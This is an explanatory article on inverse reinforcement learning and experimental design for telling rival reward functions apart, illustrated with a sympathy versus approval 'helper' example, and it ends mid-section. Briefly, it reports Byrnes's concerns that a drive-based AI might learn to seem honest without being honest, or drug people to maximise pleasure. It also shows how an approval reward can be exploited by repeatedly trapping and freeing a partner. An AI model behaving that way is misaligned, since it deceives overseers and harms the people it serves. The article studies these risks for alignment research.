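# Designing test environments that discriminate between rival reward hypotheses

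## What are rival reward hypotheses, and why does ordinary behaviour not settle them?

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, a reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what happens to the agent, which learns to act in ways that maximise the total. Some psychologists and neuroscientists describe animals and people in the same terms, with pain as a negative reward and food during hunger as a positive one. A reward hypothesis is a possible account of which reward function a particular agent has. Two hypotheses are rivals when they name different reward functions and both fit everything the agent has done so far. Comforting a crying friend, for example, is consistent with either responding to the friend's distress or wanting the friend's good opinion.

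A discriminating environment is a situation in which rival reward hypotheses predict clearly different behaviour. To find one, a researcher has to work out what an agent with each reward function would do in situations nobody has yet observed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, faces this problem in practice as he tries to specify the innate drives behind human kindness well enough to write them into a machine.

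### A helper and a trapped partner

A Markov decision process is the usual formal description of an agent's situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it by five elements: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function and a discount factor. For comparing reward hypotheses, it helps to separate the reward function, which belongs to the agent, from the states, actions and transition rule (the dynamics), which make up the environment and stay the same whatever the agent cares about. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state.

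The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) offers a second interpretation, in which the process has a probability of 1 − γ of ending permanently at each step. With γ = 0.9, the agent behaves as if the process had a one in ten chance of ending at each step.

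Suppose, with invented numbers, that a helper is in a room where a partner is stuck behind a door. The partner can be in one of three states, which are stuck, just out, or out for a while. At each step the helper can rest or open the door, which takes 2 units of effort. Opening the door puts the partner outside at the next step, and resting leaves a stuck partner stuck.

A helper with a sympathy drive receives −1 for every step its partner spends stuck. If it rests for ever, it receives −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 and so on, which sums to −10. If it opens the door at once, it receives −1 for the current step and −2 for the effort, a total of −3, so it opens the door. A helper with an approval drive instead receives nothing while the partner is stuck, and +4 when the partner gets out, turns round and looks pleased with the helper. Resting brings 0 and opening the door brings −2 + 0.9 × 4 = 1.6, so this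 helper opens the door too.

The two reward functions produce the same policy here, so each rescue is equally probable under either hypothesis, and no number of rescues would change the odds between them. A helper that merely enjoys working the latch would also behave identically. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the general point that if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour under the same dynamics, no estimation method can tell them apart from that behaviour alone. Some pairs produce the same behaviour across a whole class of environments, for mathematical reasons, but a change to the room can make sympathy and approval produce different behaviour.

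### Inferring a reward and installing one

Researchers use discriminating environments for two tasks that are easy to confuse. The first is inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an existing agent's unknown reward function from its behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two motives for it in 2000. They wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function for building a machine that performs well in some domain. They thought the reward function was often a more compact description of behaviour than a full list of what the agent does in each state. Their early method looked for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour beat every alternative by a margin. It needed the margin because more than one reward function could fit the demonstrations.

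The second task goes from reward function to behaviour. A researcher writes a candidate drive into a simulated agent, lets the agent learn, and compares its behaviour with that of people or animals. The reward function is already known, and the open question is whether it produces the right behaviour. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) illustrates how much this small piece of code matters with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself. AlphaZero gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the two signs were swapped, the same learning algorithm would become superb at losing.

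The two tasks fail in different ways. Inverse reinforcement learning needs an assumption about how the agent turns reward into action, for instance that it plans well, and an error in that assumption distorts the inferred reward. In the simulation task, agents may fail to match human behaviour because of the learning algorithm or their simulated upbringing, even if the drive is correct. If simulated agents with an approval drive come to help one another as children do, the drive was sufficient for helping in that learner and that environment, but children may still help for some other reason. Both tasks need environments in which the candidate rewards lead to different behaviour, and a situation found for one task can often be used for the other.

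### Byrnes's two candidate drives

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem (discussed in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*). The learning subsystem includes the cortex and starts out largely blank. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify its circuits. It contains the innate drives, so it acts as the reward function.

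Social drives are difficult for any such scheme to explain, because the concepts a person learns, such as "Zoe is upset", are unlabelled patterns in the cortex that differ from brain to brain, so the genes cannot refer to them. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes suggests a solution. Innate detectors, such as those for faces and voices, signal that another person is present or in mind. That signal briefly diverts attention from one's own bodily sensations, so any feeling the cortex represents at that moment probably concerns the other person. Predictors that learned from one's own feelings then translate that feeling into a form the steering subsystem can use.

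What Byrnes calls the compassion/spite circuit produces a reward of roughly r = f × a × p, where p is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is the jolt of arousal that marks the encounter as important. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he sorts the occasions on which the circuit fires into four groups.

| | Other person's attention is elsewhere | Other person is thinking about oneself |
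|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: the friend's pleasure feels good and the friend's suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: being liked and credited feels good, being blamed feels bad |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: the enemy's suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: picking a fight feels good |

On this account, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward come from the same circuit firing in two kinds of situation. Approval Reward needs no separate circuit because the shared one fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact with us or says hello, and at those moments that person is usually thinking about us. People can still differ in how often the circuit fires in each kind of situation. Byrnes imagines a woman who barely reacts to seeing a stranger across a room but reacts reliably when someone looks directly at her. Over the years, her circuit would fire mostly when others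 were thinking about her, and she would come to care more about being admired than about how people feel in general. A simulation could therefore also test whether the two rewards share one circuit or have separate ones.

Rival reward hypotheses predict much of the same everyday behaviour. Sympathy Reward makes a friend's relief rewarding, which leads to helping. Approval Reward makes credit rewarding, and in *Social drives 2* (2025) Byrnes remarks that when credit-seeking goes well, people call it a desire to help. He also considers a third theory, that people want prestige and treat everything else as a means to it. If he brings Zoe good news, then under the prestige theory he looks forward to her thinking more highly of him later, whereas under his own theory he wants her pleasure at that moment. He thinks his theory is right but concedes that both predict more or less the same behaviour.

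This proposal is far from established neuroscience. Byrnes is confident of the division into two subsystems, but describes the specific social circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best". So far as he knows, nobody has identified the neurons that would encode friend and enemy. He calls the work armchair hypothesising that needs experimental data, and agrees that its premise, that the brain runs on reinforcement learning, is controversial, partly because researchers define the term differently. He has since released the 2024 essay as a preprint, most recently revised in May 2026, but it is still a theoretical sketch.

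The distinction matters to Byrnes because he wants to know what would happen if programmers put such drives into an AI that learns as the brain does. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he argues that a powerful AI with Sympathy Reward alone would maximise pleasant feeling without regard to what people want, for example by keeping everyone permanently drugged. Approval Reward would push against that through pride and respect for other people's preferences. It also has dangers, since seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, and Byrnes worries that this sort of kindness might not survive an extreme imbalance of power. He thinks some strength of Sympathy Reward should have a useful effect without overwhelming everything else, but he does not know what that strength is. A programmer who attributed human decency to the wrong reward could easily strengthen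 the wrong one. Byrnes lists test protocols among the things his plan still lacks.

### Reward, desire and behaviour

A reward function is several steps removed from anything an observer can see. Byrnes uses "reward" to mean a signal inside the brain, such as the one set off when a hungry mouse eats cheese, rather than the cheese itself. A desire is a learned concept, such as a nap or world peace, that was active just before a reward arrived and now seems good in itself. Behaviour depends on desires, beliefs and the available options.

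One reward function can therefore produce very different desires. Approval Reward makes a teenager want baggy jeans in one circle of friends and skinny jeans in another. Different reward functions can also produce the same behaviour, as with the helper, whose habit of opening the door could come from either drive. Byrnes holds that a desire lasts only while it predicts reward, but unlearning it takes time, so an agent moved to a new environment may at first act on desires it learned in the old one.

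Plain English is a poor guide to what a reward function contains. Byrnes compares a penalty for lying, which sounds wise, with a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds dangerous. They are the same penalty, because both can be applied only when someone detects the lie. The word "sympathy" is similarly misleading. Sympathy Reward makes the sight of suffering unpleasant, and a person can end that unpleasantness by helping or by looking away.

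### What makes an environment discriminating

The obvious way to separate the two drives is to have a concealed lever open the door, so that the partner never learns that anyone was involved. The sympathy-driven helper still gets −3 for pulling the lever and −10 for resting, so it pulls the lever. The approval-driven helper no longer gets the +4, so it rests, because pulling the lever now gives it −2 and resting gives it 0.

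Byrnes's version of Approval Reward is harder to detect. In it, people get a small reward merely from imagining how they would look to someone they admire, and he suspects they do this thousands of times a day. Suppose imagined approval is worth a tenth of actual approval, or 0.4. The hidden helper still rests when pulling the lever carries a penalty of 2, since 0.9 × 0.4 is only 0.36, but it pulls the lever when the penalty is 0.3. Helping in private is therefore weak evidence of sympathy when the penalty is small.

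A high price alone does not solve this problem, because nobody knows how strong the drives are, and an approval drive 25 times stronger would pay a price of 2 even in secret. Comparing the two rooms is more informative. The sympathy-driven helper will pay up to 9 whether or not the partner can see who helped, while the approval-driven helper will pay up to 3.6 in the open and 0.36 in hiding, a tenfold drop that does not depend on the drive's strength. Byrnes believes people have both drives. In that case the limits add up to 12.6 in the open and 9.36 in hiding at the strengths used here, and the gap between them measures the approval part. The gap still depends on the size of the echo. If an imagined audience affects someone as much as a real one, the gap disappears and comparing the rooms no longer distinguishes the drives.

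Adding an exit gives a less expected result. Suppose the partner is back in plain view, opening the door again carries a penalty of 2, and the helper can leave the room for a penalty of 0.5. If suffering no longer affects the helper once it is out of sight, the sympathy-driven helper does better by leaving (−1.5) than by helping (−3). The approval-driven helper stays, since opening the door still gives it a net reward of 1.6. An experimenter who took helping as the sign of sympathy would therefore mistake each helper for the other. Byrnes cites Approval Reward as part of the reason people keep paying attention to a suffering friend.

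Situations in which the drives favour opposite actions make more robust tests, because changing a drive's strength does not change which action it favours. One of Byrnes's examples is slipping a perfect antidepressant into the drink of an unhappy friend who has refused it. Sympathy Reward encourages this, while Approval Reward discourages it. The contrast remains even if the act is secret, since imagined disapproval discourages it just as real disapproval would. Such a test needs a more complicated environment than a room with a door and a lever, because the partner must have wishes that can differ from its momentary pleasure, and the agent must be able to tell the two apart.

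## Which differences between reward functions can any environment reveal?

Before looking for an environment that discriminates between rival reward functions, an experimenter needs to know whether one can exist. That depends largely on whether the reward attaches to a state, an action or a change of state. This distinction also determines whether testing in a second environment is useful.

### What one environment leaves open

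Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Their condition is simplest when the reward depends only on the agent's state, the version that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

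R is the list of rewards, one per state. P_π is the table of probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a is the same table for an agent that always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying R by (I − γP_π)⁻¹ gives the expected discounted total reward from each state onwards if the agent follows its policy. The inequality therefore requires that no single departure from the policy leads, on average, to a next state with a higher total.

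The helper's room from the previous section shows how little this settles. If we ignore effort for now, we can write S, J and O for the rewards when the partner is stuck, just out, and out for a while. For a helper that opens the door, with a discount of 0.9, the total reward is J + 9O starting from "just out" and S + 0.9(J + 9O) starting from "stuck". Opening is optimal when the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to 0.1J + 0.9O ≥ S. Half of all possible triples (S, J, O) satisfy this one inequality, including sympathy (−1, 0, 0), approval (0, 4, 0) and three zeros.

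A second room adds a second inequality. With the concealed lever, the partner goes straight to "out for a while", and pulling the lever is optimal only if O ≥ S. If the helper rests there instead, S must be at least as large as O, which contradicts sympathy's values (S = −1, O = 0) but not approval's (both zero). Each new experiment can rule out more of the remaining reward functions.

### Differences that are only a matter of units

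Some reward functions cannot be told apart in any environment. Amin and Singh define two reward functions as behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, dynamics and discount. They prove that this happens exactly when one reward function is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Rescaling every reward function so that its worst state gets 0 and its best gets 1 gives all equivalent reward functions the same standard form.

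In standard form, sympathy becomes (0, 1, 1) and approval becomes (0, 1, 0). The forms differ, so some environment must separate the two drives. However, a sympathy drive of −1 per step and one of −100 per step have the same form, so no environment can distinguish them. An experimenter can measure a drive's strength only relative to something else the agent cares about, such as effort.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal behavior unchanged only if the agent keeps receiving rewards whatever it does. If leaving the room ended the rewards, an extra 1 per step would give the agent a reason to stay, so the experimenter has to treat having left as a state with its own reward.

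No series of experiments can rule out the all-zero reward, because an agent that cares about nothing may do anything, including opening every door as a sympathetic helper would. Amin and Singh therefore count a method as successful if it recovers every other reward function up to scale and shift. They group the all-zero reward with scale and shift as representational ambiguity. All other ambiguity is experimental, meaning that the rewards are not equivalent but agree in the environments tried so far.

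### Removing the rest by binary search

An experimenter who could impose any dynamics could remove all the experimental ambiguity with few experiments. Amin and Singh's method first finds the best and worst states. The experimenter sorts the states into pairs and gives the agent two actions, one that keeps it in its current state and one that moves it to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which state it prefers. Because a policy specifies a choice in every state, one experiment compares all the pairs at once and halves the list of candidates. With 100 states, seven experiments find the best state and seven more find the worst.

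The experimenter then makes those two states inescapable and places every other state on a scale between them. In each remaining state, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it stays, the state is worth at least as much as the gamble. The experimenter adjusts α and repeats the experiment, halving the range of possible values for every state at once. Seven rounds bring each reward to within 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, making 21 experiments in all. In general, the number of experiments grows as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

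For the helper, the two standard forms disagree only on the state "out for a while", so the test is built around that state. The helper chooses between leaving its partner there for ever and tossing a coin that leaves the partner either stuck for ever or for ever just out and looking pleased. The sympathy-driven helper declines the toss because it values the first option at 1 and the toss at 0.5. The approval-driven helper accepts because it values the first option at 0 and the toss at 0.5. Nobody can build this room, because nobody can freeze a person at the moment of gratitude, and Amin and Singh also consider such control unrealistic. The method is valuable as a proof that, for rewards attached to states, experiments can resolve everything except scale, shift and the all-zero reward.

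### Choosing among mazes

A more typical experimenter can change the environment by moving walls. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, also gives a small reward, which the agent collects when y lies on a shortest path. Making x harder to reach shows whether the agent will go to y instead, and the point at which it switches shows how rewarding y is compared with x.

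Suppose square x gives a reward of 10, square y gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.8. Moving a reward k steps farther away multiplies its value by 0.8^k, so the two squares are equally attractive when 10 × 0.8^k = 1, which gives k = ln 0.1 / ln 0.8, or about 10.3. If x is 10 steps farther away than y, it is worth 1.07 times as much as y, and the agent still goes to x. At 11 steps, x is worth only 0.86 times as much, so the agent goes to y instead.

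An experimenter who sees the switch between 10 and 11 steps can infer that the reward for x is between 9.3 and 11.6 times the reward for y. In a maze without a detour that long, the agent would go to x every time, and its choices would set only a lower limit on the ratio. The calculation also requires knowing the discount. If the discount were actually 0.9, the same switch would imply a ratio of about 3.

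When the available environments are limited, Amin and Singh choose among them with a greedy rule. For each environment, they find the response that would eliminate the least of the surviving region, among all the responses that a surviving reward function could produce. They then select the environment for which this minimum is largest. An experiment never eliminates more late in a series than it would have earlier, which gives the rule a guarantee. If the region's initial volume is at most V, then n × ln(V/ε) greedy experiments eliminate as much, to within ε, as the best possible strategy could guarantee with n experiments.

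They tested the greedy rule on 10-by-10 grids in which one random square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the others gave none. Exact calculation is impractical, so in each round the program compared ten sampled mazes using 1,000 sampled reward functions. They measured error as the largest mistake on any square, averaged over 20 simulations. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5 even for the best combination of 100 random mazes and ten settings of the inference method. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random selection methods. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

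The minor rewards were worth 1, so an estimate with an error of 0.97 could miss one of them almost entirely, while an estimate with an error of 0.27 could not. However, the simulated agent planned perfectly, and the program had access to its complete policy in each maze. When the program was given only the paths the agent took, it had to estimate what the agent would have done elsewhere. Later algorithms for choosing environments can allow for agents that make mistakes.

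### Potential shaping

Amin and Singh's short list of hidden differences grows once rewards can attach to transitions, meaning changes from one state to another. Potential shaping takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The extra terms cancel along any path, except for −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. The agent receives γΦ(s′) on moving to s′ and loses Φ(s′) one step later, which is the same amount after discounting. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping never alters the optimal policies. They also found that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can alter those policies unless one assumes more about the environment.

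The sympathy drive gives −1 for each step the partner is stuck. If Φ is −10 for "stuck" and 0 for "out", the new reward is −1 − 9 + 10 = 0 for a step on which the partner stays stuck, −1 + 0 + 10 = 9 for a release, and 0 − 9 − 0 = −9 for a recapture. A helper with the original reward is penalised for every step its partner is stuck. A helper with the new reward is indifferent to continued captivity, but gets 9 when it ends and loses 9 when it starts. Under either reward, opening the door at once, for an effort of 2, beats resting forever by 7.

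The penalty for recapture is essential. Suppose that a helper could shut its partner in again without the partner noticing who did it. The approval drive gives a reward of 4 for each release and subtracts nothing for recapture, so locking the partner up and freeing it again yields a net gain of 1.44. Under either the suffering penalty or the relief reward, the same cycle yields a net loss of 2.7. Ng, Harada and Russell traced some well-known bugs in artificial rewards to extra rewards that do not come from a potential. An experimenter can use this bug to distinguish approval from sympathy by including a door that the helper can also close.

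In the original room, using the latch always releases the partner, so a reward of 9 for using the latch while the partner is stuck also fits the same behaviour. The table compares the three rules when using the latch subtracts 2 from the total. It lists the total for the chosen action first and the total for the alternative second.

| | Working door, discount 0.9 | Dead door, discount 0.9 | Working door, discount 0.5 |
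|---|---|---|---|
| **Suffering penalty** (−1 per step stuck) | Opens: −3 against −10 | Rests: −10 against −12 | Rests: −2 against −3 |
| **Relief reward** (+9 on release, −9 on recapture) | Opens: 7 against 0 | Rests: 0 against −2 | Opens: 7 against 0 |
| **Latch reward** (+9 for working the latch) | Opens: 7 against 0 | Keeps working the latch: 70 against 0 | Opens: 7 against 0 |

The latch reward depends on the state and action, so it matches the suffering penalty only if that action opens the door. The relief reward depends on the release itself, so it matches the suffering penalty however the door behaves. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general result that rewards on transitions that differ only by shaping and positive scaling rank all policies identically under every possible dynamics, provided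 the discount stays the same.

The suffering penalty and the relief reward are the same hypothesis for the purpose of predicting a perfect planner at that discount. They may differ for an agent that is still learning, since Ng, Harada and Russell found that shaping can greatly shorten learning. Anyone building a drive into a machine would have to take this possible difference into account.

### Chance outcomes

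When an action has uncertain results, an observer learns only its average reward. If a door opens half the time, a helper that gets 2 for succeeding and a helper that gets 2 for failing both receive 1 on average for trying, so they behave alike. A door that opens nine times in ten separates them, because trying is now worth 1.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, if the agent chooses noisily in certain standard ways, one environment hides only two kinds of difference: potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave its average unchanged. A perfect planner's behaviour reveals less, because it shows which action is best but not by how much.

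Skalse and Abate give a more dramatic example, a grid with a slippery floor where an agent trying to go right may drift diagonally. Two reward functions both favour going right on this floor, but one of them favours going left once the floor is dry. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward function learned under one set of dynamics may be as wrong as possible under another, even if the two sets of dynamics differ in only a single state.

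That is a warning to anyone who wants to reuse a learned reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) addresses the same problem with a rule for choosing among the policies that the surviving rewards recommend in a new setting. An experimenter can instead use the disagreement between those policies to tell the rewards apart. But the result concerns the worst case. A small change in dynamics completely separates some pairs of rewards, and sympathy and approval may not be such a pair.

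### Can an experimenter vary the discount?

The last column of the table shows that changing the discount reveals the difference between suffering and relief. This is easy with a simulated agent, because the programmer sets the discount, but animals and people already have their own. Comparing a patient person with an impatient one would help only if both had the same reward function, and whether they do is usually in question.

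An experimenter can imitate a lower discount by ending the session at random. If the helper's own discount is 0.9 and the session has a 4 in 9 chance of ending after each step, the combined discount is 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. The helper with the suffering penalty should then rest, while the one with the relief reward should still open the door. A known final step has a similar effect, because freeing the partner at that step prevents no further suffering within the session but still earns the relief reward. Both designs assume that the helper doesn't care what happens after the session. A sympathetic helper that expects its partner to remain stuck overnight has good reason to open the door even at the final step.

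People may not discount by the same factor at every step. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, so that each further step of delay matters less than the one before. Potential shaping cancels only if the factor is constant, so the suffering penalty and the relief reward could produce different behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter. An observer who assumed a constant factor would misinterpret that behaviour.

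### When two environments are enough

A perfect planner opens the door whether opening is slightly better or vastly better, so its choices reveal little about its reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a noisy agent that maximises its discounted reward plus λ times the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. The probability of an action is then proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the total the agent expects if it takes that action. If one action is better than another by λ, the agent chooses it about 2.7 times as often, so an observer can infer the size of the gap from the frequencies. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that under this assumption a constant reward, such as the all-zero reward, can no longer explain all behaviour.

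One environment is still not enough for rewards on states and actions. Cao and his co-authors prove that every reward function consistent with a policy has the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T gives the transition probabilities and v can be any function of the state. With n states and k actions there are n × k unknown rewards but only n × (k − 1) independent choice frequencies, which leaves one free number per state. Those free numbers are a shaping potential with its sign reversed. More data from the same environment cannot remove this freedom, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite lists of states.

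An assumption can remove this ambiguity, but a false one can lead an observer to the wrong reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2026 proof by van der Laan and colleagues that the reward is fixed exactly if some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. An observer might naturally choose resting as that policy and set its reward to zero. But to a sympathetic helper, resting beside a stuck partner is worth −1, so the observer would recover the latch reward instead.

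The two-environment theorem of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch covers two agents with the same reward function but different dynamics or discounts. If the two environments are different enough, the agents' choice frequencies determine the reward up to an added constant. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues gave a computable test for whether the environments are different enough. For each action, they place the matrix I − γT for the first environment beside that for the second, then stack the results. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of the stacked matrix, its number of linearly independent rows, is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

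For the working door and the dead door, with two partner states and a discount of 0.9, the rows are as follows.

| Helper's situation | Working door: stuck | Working door: out | Dead door: stuck | Dead door: out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rests, partner stuck | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rests, partner out | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Works latch, partner stuck | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Works latch, partner out | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

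The last row repeats the second, so the rank is 3, the required 2 × 2 − 1. These two rooms would therefore identify any reward on states and actions. Yet a helper with the relief reward would behave in both rooms just as if it had the suffering penalty, so the method would wrongly identify that penalty as its reward, with no sign of the error. The theorem's uniqueness result depends partly on the assumption that each state and action has the same reward in both rooms, but the relief reward is given for working the latch only where the door opens.

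Rolland and colleagues found that the condition often holds. It held for all 100 of their randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions. It also held for two versions of a 100-square grid, both when the agent's moves were random 40% of the time in one and 20% in the other, and when only the discount factor differed. Kim and colleagues showed that a single environment with a fixed time limit can sometimes be enough if actions are deterministic and the agent can reach enough combinations of state and action.

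An experiment can meet the condition and still be impractical. If the second door sticks only a little more often than the first, small errors in the estimated frequencies can hide the difference between the rooms. Large differences in value between actions are also hard to measure, because an agent takes an action that is worse by seven times λ only about once for every 1,100 times it takes the better one. The observer must also know λ and trust that the noise takes the assumed form. Rolland and colleagues extend their results to a broader family of noise models, but leave open whether any of them describes real behaviour better. Even if the noise model were right, a helper's mistaken belief about what the latch does would distort the inference.

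Social situations add a difficulty because the partner also makes choices. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that when one player's policy is fixed, the other's choices reveal only a reward averaged over the first player's actions. If a partner always smiles after a rescue, it is therefore hard to tell what the smile contributes to the reward. A confederate who smiles after some rescues and scowls after others varies the dynamics in the way the theorems require.

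Nobody in the experiment may be able to control some other parts of a social scene. Rolland and colleagues prove that if a feature of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and everything else, no number of environments can identify the whole reward. In their model of a firm's investment decisions, which included productivity shocks the firm could not influence, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. They recovered the exact reward after assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities. A short list of candidate drives helps in the same way because it reduces the unknowns to a few weights, but the result depends on the quality of the list.

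Experimenters often don't need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues also give a weaker condition, under which observing an agent in two environments is enough to predict its behaviour in a third. The condition holds when observing the agent in the third environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In a grid with changing winds, observations under four wind patterns were enough to predict behaviour under new ones, although the reward itself remained unidentified. Experimenters can use the same condition to rule out test environments that are not worth building, because every hypothesis that fits the existing observations predicts the same behaviour there.

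If a bystander enters and leaves the helper's room on a fixed schedule, the helper's choices can't reveal whether it simply enjoys company, because that enjoyment adds the same amount to its reward whatever it does. Giving the helper a bell that summons the bystander makes company depend on its actions, so the effort it will spend on ringing the bell measures how much it values company.

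## How is an experiment scored for its power to separate hypotheses?

Even when an environment can separate two drives in principle, separating them may still take hundreds of trials. People and animals do not help every time, whatever their motive, so a single choice usually shifts the odds between hypotheses only a little. An experimenter who can build several environments needs to predict how far each would shift those odds. Statisticians have been developing scores to predict this since the 1960s.

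### The gap between predictions

*Robust discrimination designs* (Wiens, 2009) describes a simple rule that Hunter and Reiner proposed in 1965. The experimenter fits both models to the data collected so far, then makes the next observation where their predictions are furthest apart. *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (Box and Hill, 1967) also uses earlier results to choose each experiment, but scores it by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about which model is right.

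Both rules need some data to start from. In 1975 Atkinson and Fedorov introduced T-optimality, which scores a complete plan before the experiment begins. Dette, Melas and Guchenko (2014), in *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs*, give the formula, which for a finite list of conditions is

T(ξ) = min over θ₂ of Σ ξ(x) [η₁(x, θ₁) − η₂(x, θ₂)]².

Here ξ(x) is the share of observations made in condition x. The experimenter assumes that model 1 is true and fixes its parameters θ₁, so η₁ is the expected result in each condition. η₂ is the prediction of the rival model, whose parameters θ₂ are free. The best plan has the largest T.

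The score uses the rival's best fit because anyone defending the rival after the experiment would adjust its parameters to the data. Only the gap that remains after this adjustment counts against it. For example, the sympathy-driven helper sacrifices up to 9 in both the open and hidden rooms, while the approval-driven helper sacrifices ten times as much in the open room as in the hidden one, however strong its drive. If all the observations come from the open room, an approval drive strong enough to make the helper sacrifice up to 9 there fits perfectly, so T is 0. The same happens if they all come from the hidden room, except that the drive has to be ten times stronger.

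Dividing the observations equally between the rooms gives T = 32.5. The best-fitting approval drive then assigns a reward of 9.8 in the open room, which is nearly right, and 0.98 in the hidden room, which is far too little. The best plan puts one observation in eleven in the open room and the rest in the hidden one. The best-fitting approval drive then assigns 16.4 and 1.64, missing by 7.4 in both rooms, and T rises to 54.2. One can recognise an optimal plan by this equality, since Dette and colleagues prove that the squared gap is the same in every condition the plan uses and no larger in any condition it leaves out.

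López-Fidalgo and Tommasi explain in *Optimal experimental design for model selection* that T determines the power of the usual likelihood-ratio test, its chance of rejecting the rival when the rival is false. An equal split would therefore need about two thirds more observations than the best plan to reach the same power. The formula suits measurements with normally distributed errors, such as the highest price a helper will pay. For other kinds of data, including yes-or-no choices, a later version replaces the squared gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, divide the probability the true model gives to each outcome by the probability the rival gives to it, then average the logarithm of that ratio over the outcomes the true model predicts.

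T-optimality awkwardly requires the experimenter to decide in advance which model is true. If the experimenter fixes approval as the true model, with prices of 3.6 and 0.36, and fits the strength of the sympathy drive, the best plan becomes an equal split. Dette and colleagues describe a symmetrical version that adds the scores for both choices of true model, weighted by importance.

The score also depends on the values chosen for θ₁. The Bayesian version calculates T for each plausible value, refitting the rival each time, and averages the results, weighted by prior probability. For example, an imagined audience might affect the approval-driven helper a tenth as much as a real one, or nine tenths as much. An equal split scores 2.62 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. Its average is 1.33, even though the experiment would almost certainly fail in the second case. Averaging also takes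 more computation, because each plausible value adds another comparison between models. Dette and colleagues report that Atkinson and Fedorov's original algorithm fails with more than five comparisons, while their own handles more than 240.

In a small simulation, *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) found that T-optimal plans improved the power of a standard test between two polynomial curves. But *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) shows that when one linear model is a special case of another, T-optimal plans usually use too few conditions to estimate all the parameters of the larger model.

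### Expected information gain

Box and Hill's approach avoids having to name a true model. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If hypothesis m has probability p(m), the entropy is H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m), in bits. Two equally probable hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and odds of nine to one leave 0.47 bits. The expected information gain of an experiment d is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

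EIG(d) = H(M) − E[H(M | y, d)],

where y is the outcome and the average runs over all outcomes, in proportion to how probable they are before the experiment.

Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung (2009), in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, write the same quantity as the average of log₂[p(m|y, d)/p(m)], which is how much the outcome raises the log probability of the true hypothesis. Bayes' rule makes that ratio equal to p(y|m, d)/p(y|d), so

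EIG(d) = Σ p(m) Σ p(y|m, d) log₂[p(y|m, d) / p(y|d)],

with the first sum over hypotheses and the second over outcomes. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes that one hypothesis predicts and the average prediction of them all. An experiment therefore scores 0 if every hypothesis predicts the same distribution of outcomes. With two equally probable hypotheses it scores the maximum of 1 bit if no outcome is possible under both.

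Suppose sympathy and approval are equally probable, and that they lead to the following invented rates of helping in three tests.

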